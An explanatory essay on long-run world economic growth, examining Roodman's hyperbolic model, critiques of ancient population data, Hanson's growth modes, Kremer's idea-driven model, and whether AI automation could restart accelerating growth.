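He mildly prefers the first row because yearly data contain booms and recessions that soon reverse, which can disguise the long-run tendency to accelerate. It also seems wrong to him to apply one set of numbers to humans before and after they had language. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the date by 19 to 26 years, more than the stated margin of error. Scaling the older figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty matters less, keeping the date between 2043 and 2050.

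Roodman also fitted the model to other series, though he thinks it suits them less well. In these fits, population becomes infinite in 2175 and output per person in 2028. The 2028 date conflicts with the 2047 date for total output, because total output is population multiplied by output per person and so would also become infinite in 2028.

### Where history surprised the model

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a lenient test because Roodman fitted the model to that same path, and the simulated histories spread out so widely that a path can stay near the middle even if its growth differs from the model's predictions for a century. In his preferred version, output reaches infinity by 1527 in half the histories that begin in 10,000 BCE.

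His stricter test checked each observation separately. He fitted the model to all the earlier data, simulated the period up to the observation's date many times, and calculated the real figure's percentile among the simulated results. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one would not make the next more likely to be high.

In this test, the model underestimated output during the industrial revolution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those predictions included data from the earlier part of the industrial revolution. Three such high rankings in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

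Recent decades deviated from the model in the other direction. When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series, every observation from 1960 onwards ranked lower than the one before. A test rejected the hypothesis that the ranks were independent (p = 0.007), since a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The table shows why by comparing actual growth with the growth that the fitted curve implies for an economy of that size. It uses Roodman's output figures and his estimates of s and B, and leaves out the shocks.

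| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1980–90 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 2000–10 | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| 2010–19 | 3.5% | 6.6% |

In the 1960s the world economy grew about twice as fast as the curve implied, but by the 2010s it was growing at only about half the implied rate. Output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With a scale effect of 0.55, that increase should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell.

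This resembles the history of population, whose growth rate departed from the curve well before its level did. It doesn't prove that output will follow the same path, because sixty years is short compared with twelve thousand, and growth has slowed and recovered before. But the departure is large and has lasted through several decades of very different economic conditions.

### Why the model gives 2047 and not 2080

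The formula for the time left can be used to check Roodman's date. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3%, it gives 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which counting from 2019 is 2080. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5% in 2019, but Roodman's own figures show growth of 2.9% that year.

The gap arises because growth in the model depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast the economy has actually been growing. On the fitted curve, an economy of $73.6 trillion grows at about 7% a year, so the simulations jump to roughly that rate as soon as they start. At 7.1%, the simple formula gives 25 years. It ignores shocks and depreciation, but those make little difference here. Depreciation is only about 0.003% a year in the preferred version, and the shocks add about three years on average, which brings the date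 to 2047.

So the forecast assumes that the economy returns to the curve at once and that its growth rate more than doubles. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 puts world output at about $123 trillion in 2026, two-thirds more than in 2019. Steady growth of 3% would give about $91 trillion, and the world economy has so far stayed much closer to that path.

The date of 2080 is easier to defend because it starts from the economy's actual growth rate. But it too assumes that the growth rate will immediately start rising with the economy's size again, after six decades in which it did not. If the rise resumed only in 2050, with growth still at 3%, the date at which the curve reaches infinity would move to 2111. A forecaster who wants a date from this curve therefore needs a reason from outside it to expect the old relationship to resume by a particular time.

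### What an infinite prediction can mean

Output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail somewhere before its final date. A stronger reason to reject it is the evidence since 1960, which suggests that it has failed already. The impossibility of infinite output is a weaker reason, because steady growth also reaches impossible levels if it lasts long enough. At 3% a year, world output in dollars would exceed the number of atoms in the universe (about 10^86, by the count Roodman mentions) in roughly 5,600 years. The economist Robert Solow complained that hyperbolic growth passes every limit "before Christmas". That is a reason to expect it to bend sooner than steady growth, but it doesn't show whether it will bend at twice today's output or at a thousand times.

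A more charitable view is that the equation describes growth well only within some range. The population formula had the same problem when extended into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is longer than any estimate of the age of the universe, yet it fitted two thousand years of data well. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, treat the different kinds of population growth over the past 12,000 years, including exponential growth and S-curves, as special cases of a single, more general equation. On this view, growth can follow a hyperbola for a while and then depart from it without paradox.

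Roodman points out that the economic version of his model treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. With delays added, output no longer becomes infinite, though it could still become enormous. The model also assumes that people invest fixed shares of their income, though they would surely change their behaviour in an economy that was doubling every year. It also leaves out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that renews slowly and is used up by production, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years earlier, exhausted the resources and collapsed to nothing.

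He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who think that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The population forecast is an example. The change in that case was a slowdown that began within a decade of the prediction, so a projected singularity is little guide to the direction of the change.

Roodman reads the infinities as a sign of instability and does not offer 2047 as a date to plan around. A system that grows faster as it gets larger tends to diverge from any steady path, upwards or downwards, so the range of possible futures is wide. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. The explosion would be finite but could be very large. He also takes seriously the possibility of a collapse, for example through environmental damage or an AI catastrophe.

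He warns against the inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% or less, concluding that a "naïve inside view underestimates the propensity for instability in the human system". This seems right as a warning against certainty, because a forecaster who looked only at the two centuries before 1700 would not have foreseen the next two. It is weaker as evidence that instability is likely soon. The model's instability comes from the same scale effect that has failed to appear since 1960, and growth in recent decades has been steadier than the model predicts. The long record is a good reason to treat a large change in the growth rate as a serious possibility, but estimating its probability and timing requires other evidence.

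## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps, and how far the ancient data can tell

In Roodman's curve, the farming and industrial revolutions are parts of one long acceleration. One can also read the same history as slow growth interrupted by two jumps. If the acceleration is smooth, forecasters can extend it to estimate when growth will become very fast, whereas another jump could come at any time or never. Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how fast the world economy grew before about 1700, when nobody was measuring it.

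### Where the ancient figures come from

For most of the record, gross world product is an estimate of population multiplied by a guess at average income. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BCE and earlier. From the year 1 onwards he uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put average income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Between dates with estimates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This can get the direction wrong, as it may have between 1300 and 1400, when his series has average income falling slightly although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. The error matters little for the long-run trend in output, which mostly reflects population, because income rose by only about two-fifths between 10,000 BCE and 1500 while population rose about a hundredfold.

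Most of the population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978 for general readers. Kremer and Roodman both rely on it for figures as far back as 10,000 BCE. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined its methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) and calls most of its country figures before 1500 little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cited a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they gave totals back to 400 BCE. They gave 35% of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000.

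They also chose some figures to fit a curve, which is a worse problem for the dispute over acceleration. They defended their world total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that, they wrote, everyone agreed on. Anyone who now fits a curve to that total is partly recovering their assumption. Agreement between sources offers little reassurance, because the sources are not independent. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's work. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a scale effect of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's 0.55, but it uses a series by the economist Bradford De Long that relies on much the same population figures.

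The population estimate for the year 1 strongly affects the apparent pattern. McEvedy and Jones estimated that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. The table gives the doubling times implied by these figures, and by the same figures with the year 1 estimate 50% higher. That change is well within the 75% margin of error that Roodman uses for that date.

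| Period | Doubling time with 170 million in the year 1 | Doubling time with 255 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 15,500 years | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 980 years | 880 years |
| 1–1500 | 1,130 years | 2,030 years |
| 1500–1800 | 280 years | 280 years |

In both columns, growth speeds up after 5000 BCE and again after 1500, but not in the 6,500 years between. That looks more like two jumps than a smooth curve, but the earlier jump depends on the figures of 4 and 5 million, which are the least reliable.

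### Garfinkel's challenge

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the most thorough case against smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. His alternative was a single change in the growth rate in the centuries around the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

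He fitted the accelerating equation to population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. The scale effect, B, was not significantly above zero until about 1750, and it was significantly below 1. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B became significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and the result disappeared without that observation. Adding the data after 1750 does not help to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few jumps, because the same method would also find B above zero in an imaginary history with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards.

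Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates of past populations, which are based on the number of remains, such as charcoal and human bones, dated to each period, corrected for the loss of older deposits. Most of the regional graphs he found have a large burst of growth, which archaeologists often attribute to intensive agriculture, followed by a long stretch of flat or falling population. Over the few thousand years around each burst, population grew about as fast as it did between the years 1 and 1500 in the standard estimates. A smooth hyperbola would not produce that pattern. But he worked from published graphs without a statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that these series are useless for the question. He concluded that a one-off industrial transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that we know little about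 premodern growth.

Newer statistical work has not settled whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, combined older compilations into 206 smoothed estimates. They find that population grew exponentially, and that this growth became about 4.5 times faster after roughly 5500 BCE. Population then stayed nearly constant at 200 million for more than 500 years around the Roman period, and grew faster than exponentially after that. Yakovenko, by contrast, fits a single exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and so treats as steady a period in which the other analysis finds a large jump. Neither analysis adds new archaeological evidence.

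### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data and agreed that the growth estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. Discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, since growth in that period was supposedly faster than the average of the previous ten thousand years. It also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth was slower than the accelerating curve predicts. That leaves mostly our prior beliefs, which Christiano thought should favour continuous acceleration with a lot of noise.

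His main reason was that a model made of several exponentials needs more parameters, so each particular version deserves a lower prior probability. Christiano had tried fitting such curves to random histories generated by continuously accelerating models. Two unrelated exponentials joined together often seemed to fit well, even though the underlying process had no jumps.

He also argued that three exponentials fit growth after 1500 terribly, because the growth rate kept rising over several centuries. This was the only period for which Garfinkel considered the data at all reliable. Garfinkel replied that an industrial transition that lasted a few hundred years and spread unevenly between countries should not look like the sum of two exponentials. He added that world population figures were still guesswork for most places in this period, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and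 maize, had given population an unusual boost. This is a reasonable defence of a transition in general, but it makes the idea harder to test, because a transition with no specified shape can fit almost any curve.

Christiano's remaining objection was that the idea of separate growth modes comes from folk history. The sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events rests, he argued, on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Garfinkel thought this a fair point but still gave some weight to economic historians, most of whom, as far as he knew, favour a distinct industrial transition. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. That is awkward for a theory in which more people produce more ideas and hence faster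 growth. Christiano answered that Europe was already growing unusually fast before 1700, and that a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China is noise at this scale. In models like Roodman's, random delays are about as long as the doubling time at that point in history, so delays of centuries were normal then but would not be now.

Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, but he objected to the hypothesis being tested, that the growth rate is proportional to size. That hypothesis requires B = 1, but the growth rate rises with size for any B above zero. With population data up to 1700, Garfinkel's range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but it includes zero and extends to roughly the value Roodman estimated for population. The premodern figures therefore count against the fastest version of hyperbolic growth, but they don't distinguish a slower version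 from exponential growth.

Roodman also argued that nobody can say how well a curve fits without a model of the errors. If a researcher models population as a curve plus an error, without specifying how the errors behave, any curve "fits", even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the errors can account for every difference between the curve and the data. A useful model has to specify how large the errors tend to be and whether one affects the next. A long run of errors in the same direction is then evidence that the curve is wrong. Roodman acknowledged that his own model does poorly by this standard, and said that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

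Roodman had already tested whether errors in the ancient figures could have produced his result. When he cut the oldest outputs to 37% of their original values, with smaller cuts for later dates, and refitted the model, B fell from 0.55 to 0.49. When he raised the oldest figures 2.7-fold, again with smaller changes later, B rose to 0.62. Replacing his income estimates with De Long's, using data up to 2000 in both cases, lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52. These tests show that the overall contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth does not depend on exact figures. They are less informative about jumps, because each of the first two moves all the old figures in the same direction. An error in the figure for year 1 alone would change the timing of the acceleration much more, as the doubling times above illustrate.

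Garfinkel conceded that B above zero was the more important hypothesis, that his document had mixed the two, and that he had never specified what result would confirm the theory. He then proposed as a standard that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, B should not be significantly below 0.5. He still leaned towards a distinct industrial transition, though he didn't think it much more plausible than noisy acceleration. The data make it hard to justify more confidence in either direction.

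### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson turned the idea of jumps into an equation. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, modelled world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/T₃) + …

W is world output at time t. Each term has its own doubling time T, and a sets its initial size. A fast-growing term can begin as a negligible part of the total but eventually overtakes the slower ones, and the whole economy then grows at its rate. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. One of them had no obvious historical meaning and made the industrial transition gradual.

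Hanson preferred a version with three terms and an adjustable transition. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^c + y^c)^(1/c), which is the simple sum when c = 1. A larger c makes the change more sudden. He estimated c at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, four terms | Doubling time, preferred version |
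|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | (no separate term) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson projected the speed of the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. In his preferred version, farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 9 and 16 days for the next mode. The four-term version gives anything from about three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive. The projection depends heavily on whether one treats the industrial revolution as one large jump or two smaller ones.

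The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. In the preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times under foraging and 7.6 times under farming, but it had already doubled 9.2 times under industry when Hanson wrote. If each mode lasted for a similar number of doublings, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He obtained 2072 by using the growth of animal brains before humans as an extra precedent, and 2067 or 2075 by counting only the doublings that happened while a mode was dominant. The four-term version gave dates from 1963 to 2162. His forecasts also changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. The final abstract of the longer paper says only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with output doubling in days.

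The model has had some success. Using only data up to 1900, the four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold. But the transition was already under way by 1900, so this didn't test whether the model could predict a new one. The preferred version has done worse since. In it, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.5% a year, halfway between their rates. World output grew about 3.5% a year in the 2010s, or a little over 4% with De Long's allowance for better and more varied goods. So Hanson's model, like Roodman's, predicted more acceleration than happened.

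Hanson also reported that his curves missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. The gap looks large enough to justify the extra parameters. But his hyperbola did not carry random shocks forward, so the comparison doesn't show whether his modes would beat a model like Roodman's, which does.

His foraging mode rests on very little evidence. He used genetic evidence for a population of 10,000 two million years ago, and a calculation by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss for a population of half a million around 750,000 BCE. Growth from 10,000 people to the 4 million of 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is exactly the doubling time in the four-term model. But the genetic figure refers to the breeding population from which living people descend, which can be far smaller than the number of people alive at the time. Roodman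 also found that Weiss's calculation seems to contain a large arithmetic error. The area and population density that Weiss assumed give 9.65 million people, more than twice the total for 10,000 BCE.

### What two jumps say about a third

Even if past growth came in jumps, it might speed up sharply again, since the world economy has already changed to a much faster mode twice. Garfinkel thought this reasoning should give a better than even chance of at least one more jump, though not by any particular date. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that whether past growth accelerated smoothly or came in jumps, history makes an explosion this century plausible enough to undercut the demand for extraordinary proof. He considers the argument from jumps somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

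The chance of a jump by a given date depends mostly on how one counts. The estimates below assume a constant chance per year or per doubling of output, and 3% annual economic growth until the next jump. The last row uses the doublings in Hanson's preferred version, plus slightly more than one doubling since 2000.

| Two transitions in | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2 million years | 0.007% |
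| 12,000 years | 1.2% |
| 27 doublings of output | 21% |

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate well. The 95% range for the last row runs from about 3% to 57%, even if the model and the count of doublings are exactly right. Christiano favours counting by doublings because past acceleration seems to have come on a timescale set by the growth rate at the time, so jumps take longer to arrive when growth is slow. This makes sense if a larger economy produces more attempts to find a faster way to grow, as Hanson suggests in one of his explanations. But that explanation brings back much of the scale effect that the stepwise reading was meant to avoid. Even at this rate, the chance of a jump in any one decade is only about 3%, so a forecaster can accept the argument and still expect ordinary growth for the next ten years.

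The jumps may also all be in the past, a possibility to which Roodman gives significant weight. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions, and that people found most of them in the last 200 years. Growth would then slow as the remaining inventions ran out, and the long record would turn out to be an S-curve. Garfinkel doubted further acceleration for a more general reason. When the growth rate of something has recently risen, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he suspects that a one-time change is usually the better explanation. The suspicion is reasonable, although someone in 1700 who treated the farming revolution as a one-time change would have missed the acceleration that soon followed.

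If another jump is coming, total output may give little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A better sign would be a small sector already growing at the new rate. In Christiano's example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy. But many small sectors grow that fast for a while, and as Hanson notes, nearly all slow down as they become limited by the size of the economy around them.

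## Why growth stopped accelerating and whether AI could restart it

Fitted curves and lists of growth modes describe acceleration but don't explain it. The leading explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports a larger population. Economists who accept this explanation generally think the loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. If they are right, forecasters should focus more on whether AI could restore the loop than on which curve will continue.

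### More people, more ideas

Economists call ideas "non-rival" because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the same plough design, for example, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. An invention takes the same effort to create whether a thousand people or a billion will use it, so a larger population has more potential inventors and also gets more out of each invention.

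Kremer built a simple model on this property. Output depends on the level of technology, A, and on population, P:

output = A × P^a

The exponent a is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. The loop has three steps:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate of q × P, where q is a constant.
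2. Better technology raises income per person above subsistence.
3. The population grows until crowding brings income back down.

If income per person always returns to the same level, P^(1−a) has to rise in proportion to A. Population then grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = q × P / (1−a)

Here 1−a is land's share of production, and Kremer thought one third was a generous estimate of it. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. Since the growth rate is proportional to population, this is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of 1.

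The model also explains why thousands of years of invention did so little for living standards. Population growth absorbed the gains. Charles Jones later built a model, in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), to match both that long stagnation and the dramatic rise in consumption per person that followed.

### Five regions that lost contact

A worldwide trend cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because many other things were changing too. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, leaving them with almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

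| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

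Those odds overstate the evidence, because size could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. A larger landmass tends to have more plants and animals worth domesticating. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, suggests that this alone might explain why Australia did not develop farming as early as Eurasia. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The loss of skills in Tasmania is harder to attribute to a shortage of crops. Tasmanians once made bone tools but later lost the ability, as one might expect if small populations struggle to preserve knowledge.

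The comparison is also better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. When Kremer adjusted his model to give the right population density for the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the table's estimate.

### The condition for acceleration

Kremer's simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. A more general version lets ideas become harder to find:

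growth rate of technology = q × R / A^d

R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and d measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, R has to rise in proportion to A^d. Doubling research effort can therefore sustain the same growth rate at a level of technology 2^(1/d) times as high.

Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in building them. Suppose that output is proportional to A × K^b, where K stands for all the accumulable inputs together and b for their share of production. Doubling K and research effort then multiplies output by 2^(b + 1/d) in the long run. Growth accelerates if

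b + 1/d > 1

because doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and the extra output pays for a larger increase next time. This is what economists mean by increasing returns.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, puts 1/d at about 0.32. The figure comes from work on the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It makes d about 3.1, so each time technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes more than eight times as much research. The table applies this value to four kinds of economy.

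| Inputs that grow with output | Their share of production (b) | Doubling them multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, but not workers | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Machines and workers, where land is a third of production | 0.67 | 1.98 |
| Machines and workers, where land is a tenth of production | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Everything | 1 | 2.5 |

Growth accelerates only in the last two rows. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the workforce grows with output. The second row makes it hard to explain all of history with one set of numbers. If ideas had been as hard to find as they are now, growth would not have accelerated in a farming economy that depended so heavily on land. Ideas were presumably easier to find then, but nobody has measured how much easier.

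### Richer people, fewer children

Population can only grow so fast, so income per person rose once technology outpaced it. Kremer pointed out that population growth would eventually slow if richer people wanted fewer children. This happened in developed countries, where fertility has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have kept rising, a change known as the demographic transition. More output now makes people richer and better educated but no longer increases the population, which moves the economy from the third row of the table above to the first.

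The timing fits growth at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes. On Maddison's figures, income per person in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 2008, with no lasting acceleration in the twentieth century. World output growth kept rising until the 1960s, while populations in poorer countries expanded and their economies began to catch up. It then fell from 4.9% a year in that decade to 3.5% in the 2010s. Population growth fell from about 2.0% to 1.2% a year over the same period, which accounts for more than half of the decline.

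The world has about six times as many people as in 1875, yet frontier growth is no faster. This refutes the simple model, in which six times as many people should bring six times the growth rate, but not the general version, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. If they do, the growth rate of technology depends in the long run on how fast research effort grows, and a large population that is no longer growing much can't raise it.

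The difficulty of finding new ideas might also have increased faster in the twentieth century, which could have ended the acceleration whatever happened to births. Davidson thinks this is possible but less likely. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, despite the difficulty of research. The third row of the table is consistent with his view. But it relies on a land share of a tenth and a single estimate of d, so it makes the demographic explanation plausible but does not establish it.

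### What to expect without AI

The theory does not support extending growth of 2% or 3% indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and they report the same tendency across a range of industries, products and firms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses their figure of about 4% a year for the growth of research effort since 1930. Dividing that by a d of 3.1 gives growth in technology of about 1.3% a year. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by 0.3% a year.

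Countries can raise research effort by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share has a limit. Once they reach it, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, whose own growth is slowing. Davidson therefore thinks that without major progress in AI, growth is more likely to slow than to stay constant. He also found that most theories of steady growth work only if some quantity takes an exact value. If that value is slightly off, growth either keeps accelerating or dies away. This made him suspect that the steady growth since 1900 is a passing phase.

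The economist Thomas Philippon goes further and doubts that productivity has been growing exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, study total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and a common measure of technology. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only about 1% sixty years later. They fitted two models to the years from 1947 to 1983, one in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year and one in which it rises at a constant rate, then used each to forecast the years to 2019. The constant-amount forecast was close, while the constant-rate forecast predicted far too much growth. Across 23 countries, errors in ten-year forecasts were 30% to 60% larger with the constant-rate model.

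A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises one reply to an earlier version of the paper, which argued that exponential growth fits longer periods better in a fair comparison. Jones and colleagues, using American data starting in 1890, still favour growth by constant amounts, but they report that the question could not be settled with data up to 1960 alone. They claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and accept that they cannot rule out a gentle upward curve.

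If American productivity keeps rising by 0.025 a year, it will be 28% higher in 2050 than in 2019. If it instead keeps growing at its 2019 percentage rate, it will be 32% higher. Whether growth is linear or exponential therefore matters a good deal for 2150 but hardly at all for the next few decades. Linear growth also doesn't rule out a jump. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. If that pattern continues, the yearly increase will stay constant until the next change, but the pattern gives no way to tell when that will come.

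### How AI could close the loop

If a company sold robots that could do any job more cheaply than a person, investors could add workers by buying robots, so labour would be accumulable again. Better ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. The economy would move to the last row of the table, where doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5. Davidson argues that we should by default expect this loop to make growth accelerate, because a similar one did so before 1880.

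He trusts this argument more than Roodman's curve because the curve has the loop built into it. The curve assumes that more output leads to more people, even through a century in which that has not held, which is why it has predicted too much growth since 1960. It also cannot predict when transformative AI will arrive, because it would become reliable only once AI could replace workers.

Ordinary growth models lead to a similar conclusion without any ancient data. In these models, investment alone cannot sustain growth, because extra machines become less useful when there are no extra people to operate them. A company that keeps buying laptops will soon have more than its staff can use. If AI could do the staff's work, this limit would disappear.

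Erdil and Besiroglu test this idea by assuming that technology stands still and that growth comes only from building more AI workers and more capital. With figures for the US economy, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of about 20% would then be enough, which is in line with past rates in Western countries. But the result is sensitive to the cost. At $30,000 per worker the required saving rate is 32%, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produced. Estimates of the brain's computation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body.

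### Bottlenecks, limits and regulation

People have automated work for two centuries, but growth has not kept accelerating. One reason is that as automated tasks get cheaper, the tasks that have not been automated become a larger part of the economy. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that even one essential task that is hard to automate could hold back growth.

Suppose that people must do a tenth of all work, that nothing can substitute for it, and that machines do the rest at no cost. Moving everyone into the remaining tenth would raise output at most tenfold. A tenfold increase over fifty years is growth of less than 5% a year, but over eight years it is 33% a year. Such a bottleneck limits how large the economy can become, but how fast it grows until then depends on how fast automation spreads. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore treat rapid automation as a separate route to explosive growth,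 though possibly a temporary one.

Land, energy and raw materials could also run short. Under the condition for acceleration, growth would still speed up as long as inputs that cannot be accumulated made up less than about a third of production. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. This is fair, but the one-third threshold assumes that each input's share of production stays constant. If nothing can replace a scarce input, its share rises as the other inputs become abundant.

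Governments might slow the process by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think that preventing explosive growth would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, which is hard to maintain when a country could gain a lot by abandoning the restrictions and the cost of training AI is falling. Davidson adds that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough for explosive growth. The effect on the world economy would take time, though. A country with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would need about twenty years to reach half of world output. Until then, the world economy would grow much more slowly than 30% a year.

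Growth of 30% a year would also be far above any on record. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, while catching up with countries that had already developed the technology. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% around 1900 was also unprecedented at the time. That is a good reason to consider 30% growth possible, but not a reason to expect it.

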